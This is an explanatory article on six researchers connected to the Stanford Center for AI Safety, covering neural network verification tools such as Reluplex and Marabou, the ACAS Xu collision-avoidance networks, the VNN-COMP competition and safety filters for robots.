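# Stanford Center for AI Safety alumni and their later safety research careers

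## Who are the six researchers, and how was each connected to the Center?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a research center in Stanford's School of Engineering. Its members develop methods for checking that aircraft, cars, robots and other systems with machine-learned parts behave safely. It has no connection with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that became active in 2022.

Guy Katz, Changliu Liu, Kyle Julian, Ritchie Lee, Anthony Corso and Haoze Wu all worked with the Center's professors and have since pursued safety research elsewhere. They are "alumni" only in a loose sense. Corso ran the Center for three years, and Wu appears on its list of people. The other four were connected to it through its professors, and Katz had left Stanford before the date of the earliest surviving record of the Center.

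### The Center and its professors

An undated prospectus for companies, from Corso's years as executive director, describes the Stanford Center for AI Safety as four professors and their research groups. Computer scientists Clark Barrett and David Dill work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Mykel Kochenderfer, in the aeronautics and astronautics department, studies how machines should make decisions when they are unsure of the facts. Dorsa Sadigh designs robots and other autonomous systems that interact safely with people. The professors said they joined forces because engineers understand the algorithms that train learned systems quite well, but people find it very hard to reason about the resulting systems, which is unsatisfactory when lives depend on them.

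Companies pay for part of the work. Under the prospectus, associate members gave $100,000 a year. Core members gave $300,000 a year, normally for at least three years, and could help define a flagship research project, sit on the board of advisors and send a visiting scholar to Stanford. Neither membership gave companies exclusive access to the results. University policy required open publication, and the researchers intended to release their software under open-source licenses.

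The Center's exact starting date is uncertain. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary chronology, uses the date of the oldest archived copy of the Center's website, 25 October 2018, because a search for a launch announcement found none. That copy shows only that the site existed by then, so the Center may be somewhat older. The first confirmation from the university came in March 2019, when Stanford announced its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and named the Center among the institute's partners.

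The Center has grown considerably since. A 2024 version of its prospectus listed fifteen professors, some from law and medicine. By the time of its *Executive Overview* (2026), Barrett, Kochenderfer and the navigation specialist Grace Gao were co-directors, membership cost between $50,000 and $300,000 a year, and the safety of large language models had become one of five research areas. The six researchers mostly come from the earlier, narrower period, when the Center typically studied small neural networks that steered vehicles.

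### Six different connections

Barrett moved from New York University to Stanford in 2016, according to Stanford University's *Clark Barrett*. Katz, who had finished a doctorate at Israel's Weizmann Institute in 2015, joined him there as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed through 2017. In 2017, Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer published Reluplex, an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks. Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, three of the Center's four professors, were therefore working together about a year before the Center had a website. Katz joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018.

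After a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, Liu spent 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher in the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which Kochenderfer directs. She moved to Carnegie Mellon in January 2019. The earliest evidence of the Center dates from her year at Stanford, but Carnegie Mellon University's *Professor Changliu Liu* lists only the laboratory as her Stanford affiliation.

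In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) produced the networks on which researchers later tried many verification methods. Julian was then a doctoral candidate in Kochenderfer's department and had published with Kochenderfer since 2016. Lee's connection was even looser. Lee worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, near Stanford, and wrote with Kochenderfer on adaptive stress testing, a way of searching simulations for likely failures. Lee was an outside collaborator of one professor, and counts as an alumnus of the Center only in a loose sense.

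Corso was the Center's executive director from 2021, the year he received his Stanford doctorate, until 2024. He was also a postdoctoral researcher under Kochenderfer, according to Coursalytics' *Anthony Corso*, a course listing. The agenda in Stanford University's *Stanford AI for Safety 2023 Annual Meeting* (2023) lists him as opening the Center's annual meeting for industrial partners. He then co-founded Terra AI, a company that makes decision tools for natural resource projects.

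Wu came to Stanford in 2018 and earned a doctorate there in 2024. Wu names Barrett as adviser and lists papers with Katz, Julian and Kochenderfer, including the 2019 paper on Marabou, the open-source verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Wu has taught at Amherst College since the fall of 2024, but the Center's *Our People* page still listed Wu as a doctoral candidate in October 2026. That page has no section for former members, so the other five not being listed is weak evidence about whether they once belonged.

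| Researcher | Connection to Stanford | Years | Post at the Center itself | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Katz | Postdoc with Barrett | 2016–2017 | None; left before its first trace | Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2018 |
| Changliu Liu | Postdoc in Kochenderfer's laboratory | 2018 | None on record | Carnegie Mellon University, January 2019 |
| Kyle Julian | Doctoral student working with Kochenderfer | Joint papers from 2016; doctoral candidate in 2018 | None on record | Not established |
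| Ritchie Lee | Co-author of Kochenderfer | No Stanford post on record | None on record | At NASA Ames during the collaboration |
| Anthony Corso | Doctorate, then postdoc with Kochenderfer | Doctorate 2021; postdoc until 2024 | Executive director, 2021–2024 | Co-founder of Terra AI |
| Haoze Wu | Doctoral student of Barrett | 2018–2024 | On its list as a doctoral candidate | Amherst College, 2024 |

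### Proof and search

The work of all six researchers draws on two approaches to safety, testing how a system behaves and proving what it cannot do. Suppose an owner wants to know whether a fence will keep her dog in. She can watch the dog for a week. If it gets out, she has found a hole, but if it stays in, she has learned only that it did not escape that week. Or she can measure the widest gap in the fence and compare it with the narrowest gap the dog can squeeze through. If the fence's gap is smaller, the dog can never squeeze through, though it might still dig its way out.

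In formal verification of a neural network *f*, the engineer chooses a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, then tries to prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. A verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. It reasons about whole regions of inputs at once, so when an exact method reports that no counterexample exists, there is none, even among the infinitely many inputs that nobody tried. The guarantee covers only the model, not problems such as a faulty sensor or a requirement that the engineer forgot to write down.

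Watching the dog corresponds to safety validation, which means searching for a system's failures, usually in simulation, and estimating how likely they are. Validation has fewer requirements than proof, so it can be applied to a complete simulated aircraft with noisy sensors and a pilot, which is far too complicated for a proof. The result is statistical. If *n* independent simulated encounters pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. After ten million clean runs, the rate could still be about three in ten million, and this bound holds only if the simulated encounters resemble the real ones.

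Kochenderfer made both points in an interview for Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025). He said engineers often run enormous numbers of simulations before they see one failure, and they need a good collection of failures to tell the different kinds apart and estimate how often they occur. His group therefore uses AI models to guide the search towards failures. But he thinks simulations can only support a case for safety, because there is "no hard guarantee that your model didn't miss something." Katz, Liu and Wu have worked mainly on proof, Lee and Corso mainly on search, and Julian on both.

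### ACAS Xu, the shared test problem

Much of this work has used the same example, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which detects nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers to pilots. Kochenderfer worked on what became ACAS X at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory before coming to Stanford. In 2014, NASA successfully flew ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, on its Ikhana aircraft.

The core of ACAS Xu is a very large lookup table. Its designers treat an encounter between two aircraft as a series of states. In each state, the system can choose one of five actions: carry on, turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. A computer calculates a score for every action in every state in advance, and in flight the system picks the action with the highest score. Seven quantities define a state: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction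 to it, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

The full table covers so many combinations of the seven quantities that it takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers can shrink it by a factor of 180 by dropping states where the scores change smoothly, and Julian and colleagues started from this reduced table. It still had 120 million states and 600 million scores, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. An ordinary computer could hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and they estimated that the older hardware already in use could comfortably hold less than 120 megabytes. Simpler compression methods lost accuracy at that size. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes still picked a different action from the table in more than 6% of states.

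So they trained a neural network to imitate the table. Each unit in such a network adds up its inputs, giving each a different weight, and passes the sum through a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The function is as simple as they come:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's five outputs are close to the table's five scores. But in many states the best and second-best actions have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them and turn the aircraft the wrong way. With the usual measure of error, the network matched the table's best action in only 72 to 74% of the states where that action was a turn. Julian and colleagues changed the measure to give more weight to errors that lowered the best action's score or raised the other actions' scores, and the figure rose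 to between 90 and 94%.

The result needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table, and differed from it in 2% of states. It was also fifty times slower, a serious problem because the system must issue advice every second with up to thirty aircraft nearby. The researchers solved this by training a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run for any given state. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 adjustable numbers, and the whole set runs slightly faster than the table.

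The compression also made the system harder to check and correct. A computer can inspect every entry in a finite table, and correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. The network is a continuous function that also gives advice at every point between the old grid points, and changing one weight in an early layer can shift that advice anywhere. When the researchers tried deleting connections to save time, the advice changed in scattered places across the map.

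In their simulations of ten million encounters, near collisions were about 25% more common with the first set of 45 networks than with the table. The researchers traced part of the problem to an abrupt jump in the table's scores that a smooth function could not follow, and another part to adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. After they changed the training to address both, the rate fell to about one encounter in 6,900, just below the table's, although the networks still reversed their own advice slightly more often. Simulation could still miss faults in situations that the ten million encounters did not cover, which is why Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, held that simulation alone could not guarantee correct behavior.

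Each ReLU in a network either passes its input through or blocks it, and once it is known which units do which, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But one of these small networks has 270 such units, so there are up to 2²⁷⁰ possible patterns, a number with 82 digits, and a proof can't check them one by one. Julian and colleagues suggested Reluplex as a way to avoid doing so, and suggested first proving that the network will always raise an alert when another aircraft is near. No one had yet used a neural network in certified, safety-critical avionics.

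## How did Guy Katz and Haoze Wu develop the proof of neural network properties?

Guy Katz helped invent Reluplex, which avoids checking most of the on-off patterns of a network's ReLUs by leaving each ReLU undecided for as long as possible. He later worked with Haoze Wu on its successor, Marabou.

### How Reluplex works

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex alone cannot handle a ReLU, because the function bends at zero. Earlier tools built for neural networks had worked only on networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

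The engineer starts by negating the property she wants to prove. To show that an output never exceeds 1, for example, she asks the program for an input that makes it exceed 1. The program represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first ignores the connection between them. The remaining constraints are linear, so simplex can solve them. If this looser problem has no solution, there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

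Usually there is a solution, but some of the pairs don't match. For example, a ReLU might have an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The program repairs the pair by changing one of the two values, which may push other variables outside their limits, and simplex then corrects those. If every pair eventually matches, the program has found a genuine counterexample. If it has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU passes its input through and one where it outputs zero. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often settles other ReLUs without a split.

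A network with one input and two ReLUs shows what a split achieves. For *x* between −1 and 1, let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

and suppose the engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1. Each ReLU can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives only *y* ≤ 2. But they can't both reach 1 together, since the first needs *x* = 1 and the second needs *x* = −1. Splitting at *x* = 0 takes this into account. When *x* is positive or zero, the second ReLU outputs zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. When *x* is negative or zero, the first outputs zero and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

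Each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so the ACAS Xu networks in this study, which had 300 ReLUs rather than the 270 mentioned earlier, have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network would lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Reluplex could therefore be useful only if real networks needed far fewer splits than the worst case.

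### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The researchers first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight easy questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the commercial solver Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

They then tested ten more demanding properties, six of which are in the table. In these networks, the action with the lowest score is best, and "clear of conflict" means the aircraft can carry on.

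| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
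| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input where the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. Signs of the fault had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Even in the hardest case, the program never went more than 69 splits deep, and splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others.

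The team also tested how far an input could move without changing the network's advice. The time each check took depended heavily on the distance. For one of the five inputs they tried, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within 0.01 of the input, and four hours to prove it within 0.1. They could prove a stronger guarantee, covering all inputs at once, only for small networks.

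### Can exact proof cope with larger networks?

These networks were tiny, but proving some of their properties with exact methods still took days of computing. Katz and Wu have tried to reduce the computation in several ways.

*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Marabou, a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex that accepts more kinds of network and can run on several processors. Wu led a 2020 paper on parallel solving, with Katz and Julian among the co-authors. Its method divides a question into independent parts and assigns them to idle processors. Marabou normally divides the range of the inputs for networks with ten inputs or fewer, such as ACAS Xu, and splits on the ReLUs for networks with more.

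By the release of *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), DeepSoI had replaced the original Reluplex procedure as the default. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, which gives a real counterexample. When it needs to split, it picks the ReLU with the greatest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed Reluplex. One engineering change also made a slow preparatory step about 60 times faster, and another more than halved the running time of the simplex engine.

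Wu also worked with Barrett, Nina Narodytska of VMware Research and two others to apply Marabou to Decima, a neural network that schedules users' jobs on a computing cluster. They wanted to know whether a user could get a job scheduled earlier by misreporting the resources it needs. According to the summary by Wu and colleagues, Marabou could analyze Decima's original design without simplifying it. It proved that misreporting would not help in the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but found some where it would. The proofs did not cover every workload the scheduler might receive.

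Another way to save work is to verify a smaller network instead of the original. Katz, Yizhak Elboher and Justin Gottschlich proposed a version of this idea, called abstraction, in 2020. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that merges units with similar ranges. If a unit's value always lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and it feeds the output with a weight of −5, it contributes between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network leaves out the unit and allows any contribution in that range.

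The smaller network can therefore produce every output that the original can, and usually some others. If none of its outputs are dangerous, the original is safe. If one is dangerous, the original may be unable to produce it, so the program checks it against the original and, if necessary, restores some detail and tries again. When the answer depends on fine differences between units, the program may have to restore most of the network, which eliminates the saving in computation.

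Airbus gave Katz's group a more practical test case, a prototype network that classifies objects on runways to help aircraft taxi safely. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), the researchers tried to prove that three common kinds of image change would not alter the network's answers. They called limited scalability a significant challenge, and left for future work larger Airbus networks, sharper images, and simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast. Airbus paid for part of the research, which is good evidence that it is interested but doesn't show that it uses such proofs to approve its systems.

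Work on Marabou continues with *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which both test new search methods on it. The largest of the handwritten-digit networks listed in the second paper has six layers of 256 units, about five times as many units as an ACAS Xu network. That is real progress, but exact proof is still far from possible for large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers, and for now it suits small networks with a narrow and important job.

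### Who checks the verifier?

When a verifier finds a fault, anyone can confirm it by running the input that triggers it through the network. An answer of "safe" comes with no such evidence. It means only that the verifier searched every case and found no fault, and a buggy verifier that skipped half the cases could give the same answer.

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results, because exact fractions would have slowed it at least tenfold. Rounding errors could make its answers wrong, so it checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks made the results more trustworthy but did not guarantee them. They suggested that future verifiers should produce proofs that another program could check.

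Katz's group published the first such method for this kind of verifier in 2022, and Marabou can now produce these proof certificates. They rely on a simple fact about linear constraints. In the example above, when *x* is positive or zero, the verifier has to show that these three statements can't all be true:

*y* − *x* = 0

*x* ≤ 1

−*y* < −1

Adding the three statements together cancels both variables and leaves 0 < 0, which is false. The statements therefore contradict each other, and anyone can check this by doing the addition. Each statement in this example has a weight of 1, but in a real network the verifier has to multiply the constraints by different weights before adding them. The list of weights is called a Farkas vector, after the theorem that guarantees one exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

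The full certificate is a tree that records every split, with a Farkas vector at the end of each branch. It also contains short proofs of any facts the verifier derived from the ReLUs. A checker confirms that the branches cover every case and then checks the arithmetic. It doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

Certificates are huge. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) noticed that verifiers save many facts that the final proof never uses. Their method works backwards from each contradiction and keeps only the facts used to derive it. It can drop even some of those if the contradiction still holds without them. For example, if a contradiction requires a sum below zero and the sum is −2, the method can drop a fact whose removal raises the sum by only 1.

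Across six sets of test problems, the best version of the new method made certificates 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, while adding 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time. On ACAS Xu, the average certificate shrank from about 302,000 Farkas vectors to 53,000, and checking it took 8 seconds instead of 66. The reduction in memory use was more important, because the old method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu questions and the simplest version of the new one never did. That version completed 107 safety proofs instead of 82, although it ran out of time on 29 questions.

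Elboher and colleagues want to combine certificates with abstraction. Their certificate would contain a proof that the smaller, abstract network is safe and a proof that it covers everything the original can do. They expect this to save a lot of space, but the work is in progress and the paper gives no measurements.

Certificates protect well against bugs in the verifier, but not completely. In 2024, Marabou could not produce them when solving in parallel, so users had to choose between faster solving and a certificate. The checker might have bugs too, so the team was developing one with its own proof of correctness. The network on an aircraft also rounds its numbers, so it may behave very slightly differently from the mathematical function in the proof.

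### Letting language models guess

Wu has also gotten reliable results from language models by separating finding a proof from checking it. This work addresses a problem in ordinary software, where a verifier must often prove something about a loop without knowing how many times it will run. To do this, the verifier needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass.

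*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to *x* and subtracts 5 from *y* until *y* is no longer positive. To prove that *x* ends up greater than *y*, it helps to notice that 5*x* + 3*y* is always 300, because each pass adds 15 and subtracts 15. When the loop stops, *y* is at most 0, so *x* must be at least 60.

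Finding an invariant takes insight, but checking one is often much easier. In Lemur, which Wu published with Barrett and Narodytska in 2024, a language model proposes invariants and a conventional verifier checks them. If the verifier can't prove a proposal, Lemur can treat proving it as a new problem and ask the model for help, or go back and try a different one. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't lead to a false proof unless the verifier is faulty.

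As language models improved, much of this machinery began to look unnecessary. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which Wu co-authored, prompts the model for one invariant and checks in parallel whether it is true and whether it helps prove the goal. The paper compares Quokka with Lemur on Lemur's set of hard problems, none of which the conventional verifier could solve alone in ten minutes. With both systems using GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 24 and Lemur solved 20.

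GPT-5.2's suggestions mostly make the verifier faster. On Wei and colleagues' larger set of 866 problems, the verifier solved 21 more with the suggestions than without them under a one-minute limit, but only one more under a 500-second limit. In a sample of 50 cases where the verifier ran out of time, only 7 of the model's invariants were wrong, while 19 repeated the statement that the verifier was trying to prove.

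Katz and Wu worked together on the 2026 study with the loop example, and the European Union partly funded the work through its RobustifAI project. They and their colleagues trained small language models on invariants taken from a verifier's proofs. The raw invariants were poor training material. For the loop above, the verifier had produced a list of 21 alternatives that was 603 characters long. The researchers had a larger language model simplify such invariants, then kept only the versions that the verifier could confirm.

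This training raised the share of correct invariants that a 4-billion-parameter model produced on hard problems from 23% to 44%. A 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, since superseded, on average solving time, at about 163 seconds compared with 193 for the verifier alone. Pinto and colleagues found that even the best models solved only a few of the 20 problems that the verifier had failed to solve.

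### What if the property is wrong?

A proof about a neural network is useful only if it proves the right property. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks were designed to favor repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property.

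Wu's work on databases suggests that such mistakes are common. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in plain English into a database query. Developers usually test them by running the query on one sample database and comparing the result with that of a human-written query, but two different queries can give the same result by chance. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), which Wu co-authored, presents a tool that searches for a small database on which the two results differ. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

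They tested ten leading systems on 1,533 questions, and measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The system that ranked first under the usual test dropped to third. SpotIt typically found a difference within four seconds. But it searched only databases with up to five rows per table, so when it found no difference, the queries might still differ on a larger database.

When the researchers examined 50 of the disagreements for one leading system, they judged that the human-written answer was wrong more often than the system's query, which was wrong in 26% of them. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The human-written query was meant to exclude two codes for normal results, but a mistake in its wording meant that it excluded only one. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the usual test but disagreed with the official answer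 under SpotIt. The official answer was wrong in 31 of them, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

Wu is also affiliated with Broadcom, which owns VMware. This connection led to two research papers co-authored with Narodytska, SpotIt and the 2026 study of invariants. Neither describes a Broadcom product.

Formal verification helps expose a bad property only when it finds a counterexample, which gives people something concrete to look at. If a property is too weak but happens to be true, the verifier will prove it without any warning. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, concern one piece of advice at a time, so they can't establish that an aircraft following a series of instructions will avoid a collision.

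## What did Changliu Liu do with verification at Carnegie Mellon?

Changliu Liu helped researchers compare verifiers such as Marabou, which grew out of her year at Stanford. She then applied verification to robots that work near people, continuing a line of work she had begun before Stanford, during her doctorate at Berkeley.

### Comparing the methods

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) described the many existing ways to verify a neural network in one mathematical framework. All five of Liu's co-authors, including Barrett and Kochenderfer, were at Stanford.

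The survey sorts the methods into three families. The earlier example, proving that *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is at most 1 for *x* between −1 and 1, shows how they differ. Reachability methods work forward through the layers, calculating a set that contains every value each layer can produce. The simplest keep just a range for each unit, which in the example proves only that *y* is between 0 and 2.

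Optimization methods treat the network as a set of constraints and look for the input that comes closest to violating the property. An exact method finds that the largest possible *y* is 1, which completes the proof. Search methods divide the problem into cases, such as positive and negative *x*, and use reachability or optimization on each case. Reluplex and Marabou combine search with optimization.

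A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. The range method above is sound, since *y* does stay between 0 and 2, but it is incomplete because it can't determine whether *y* stays below 1. Many methods sacrifice completeness for speed, but a safety proof requires soundness.

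Liu and colleagues also rewrote the methods in the programming language Julia, as a toolbox called NeuralVerification.jl, so that they all took the same problems and returned the same kinds of answer. The code was mainly for teaching and sometimes differed from the originals. For example, theNeuralVerification.jl version of one method, DLV, was incomplete, although the original was complete. A poor result in the toolbox therefore didn't prove that the original program was poor.

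Liu took the material to a workshop at Stanford in June 2019 and later turned it into a standalone online course, Neural Verification. Since 2019 she has also taught a course at Carnegie Mellon on provably safe robotics, which covers the design of safe robots and the verification of their networks.

Her group then built a faster toolbox, *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024), which combines several leading methods, can use graphics processors and handles more kinds of network. They tested it on the first ACAS Xu property, on which Reluplex had spent 110 hours without settling all 45 networks. It averaged 3.3 seconds per network, compared with 8.4 for the verifier α,β-CROWN and 13.6 for Marabou. The test covered only one of the ten properties, and newer hardware explains some of the gain since 2017.

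### The yearly competition

Verification tools change every year, so a survey of them soon becomes outdated. In 2020 Liu co-founded the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which the organizers run every tool on the same problems. Each problem consists of a network in the standard ONNX file format, a property in the standard VNN-LIB format, and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, whose time limits normally total no more than six hours. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

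*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current scoring rules. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. There is no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with a thousand problems doesn't outweigh one with twelve.

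Marabou came second in 2023. Wu joined the organizers for the 2024 round and co-wrote the reports on that round and the 2026 one. But α,β-CROWN, which came from outside the Stanford groups, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois leads its team. Wyllie reported the team's fourth consecutive win in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (2024).

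α,β-CROWN works mainly by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. In the example above, the line (*x* + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(*x*), and the line (1 − *x*)/2 is never below ReLU(−*x*). The two lines add up to 1, so *y* is at most 1, and the proof needs no split. In larger networks, the bounds from these lines are usually somewhat loose. The program then adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten the bounds, and splits ReLUs into cases only where that isn't enough. Graphics processors can do this arithmetic for many cases at once.

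It won again in 2026, with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Marabou was not among the thirteen entrants, so the result doesn't show how it would have done.

A high rank is good evidence that a tool can solve many problems of the chosen kinds within the time allowed. It is weaker evidence that the tool will do well on new problems, because the entrants vote on which benchmarks to include and can tune their tools for each one. Some problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered as a baseline, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

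A high rank also doesn't prove that a tool is sound. The organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, they can catch the error only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks address this with problems whose answers are known, or with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs from the tools, which would make the certificates that Katz's group developed part of the contest.

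### Safety filters for robots

The survey did not cover closed-loop safety, which depends on how a controller and its robot behave together over time. Liu had worked on this kind of safety before coming to Stanford. In 2014 she and Masayoshi Tomizuka published the safe set algorithm, a method for keeping robots from harming the people around them.

The algorithm uses a safety index, written φ, which is a number that measures danger. When φ is zero or more, the robot is too close to danger and φ has to fall. A safety filter enforces this rule. It takes the action *u*₀ that the robot's planner wants and finds the action *u* that solves

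minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to dφ/d*t* ≤ −η whenever φ ≥ 0

where η is a small positive number. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, and no change when φ is negative.

Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a person who is standing still. Let *d* be the distance between them in meters and *u* the robot's speed towards the person in meters per second. If the robot should stay at least half a meter away, a suitable index is φ = 0.5 − *d*, which rises at the rate *u*. With η = 0.1, the filter allows any speed at two meters but requires *u* ≤ −0.1 at half a meter. If the planner commands 0.4 meters per second forwards at that point, the robot backs away at 0.1 meters per second instead.

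A real robot can't reverse instantly, so the index should also take account of its speed *v* towards the person:

φ = 0.5 − *d* + *kv*

The filter now controls the acceleration *a*, and the rule becomes *v* + *ka* ≤ −0.1. With *k* = 0.5 and a speed of 1 meter per second, the filter activates at 1 meter and requires braking of at least 2.2 meters per second squared. If the motors can brake at only 2, no available action satisfies the rule and the guarantee fails. With *k* = 1, the filter activates earlier, at 1.5 meters, and requires braking of only 1.1.

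The designer therefore has to show that a permitted action exists in every state where the filter might need one. In this example, a little algebra is enough to show this. When a neural network calculates the index, the designer needs a verifier, so the problem draws on both of Liu's lines of work.

### Proving that a learned filter is safe

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, trained a network to judge actions directly. Its output *Q*(*x*, *u*) is zero or less if the network considers action *u* safe in state *x*. They then tried to prove two statements about every state and action with *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0:

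1. The state *x* is not already unsafe.
2. After action *u*, the robot reaches a new state in which at least one action also has a *Q* of zero or less.

If both statements are true, the robot can stay safe forever, because it starts in a safe state and each approved action leads to another safe state with another approved action. To check the second statement, the researchers trained another network to suggest the next action. If the suggestion always works, a suitable action always exists. The researchers used the solver Gurobi to search for counterexamples and retrained the network on any they found.

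A network can pass this test by approving nothing, which makes it safe but useless. The ordinary network that Li and colleagues used for comparison did this. Their own design processes the state and the action in separate branches and multiplies the results, because the danger of an action depends on the state in which the robot takes it. They measured how much each network still approved, with 0 meaning nothing.

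| Task | Ordinary network, verified | New network, before final verification | New network, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pushed along a line | 0 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Object pushed around a plane | 0 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 0 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The new network passed in all four tasks and still allowed a useful range of actions, although verification made it more cautious. The tasks were small simulated problems with only three to six input numbers.

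The researchers call the filter "model-free" because a robot can use it without equations for its own motion. The proof still requires those equations because the second statement is about the state that follows an action, which the verifier has to calculate from a model.

Liu's group has turned similar problems into a VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve. It combines the robot's equations of motion, its controller and its safety network into one network, so that an ordinary verifier can check the closed loop. Cersyve covers every state within the robot's limits, whereas most benchmarks cover small regions around particular inputs.

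### What if the model is wrong?

Like the ACAS Xu proofs, these proofs cover only the model, so they may not apply to a real robot that brakes more slowly or misjudges a distance. Humanoid robots make the problem worse because they have many joints and can hit something with any part of their bodies.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used *SPARK*, a toolkit from Liu's laboratory, to compare five safety filters on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. With the best filter, the robot reached its goals without a collision in every trial with ten moving obstacles, but in only 85% of trials with fifty. The team also tested filters on a real G1, which moved its arms away when a person's hand came too close and then resumed its task. These demonstrations did not prove that the whole robot was safe.

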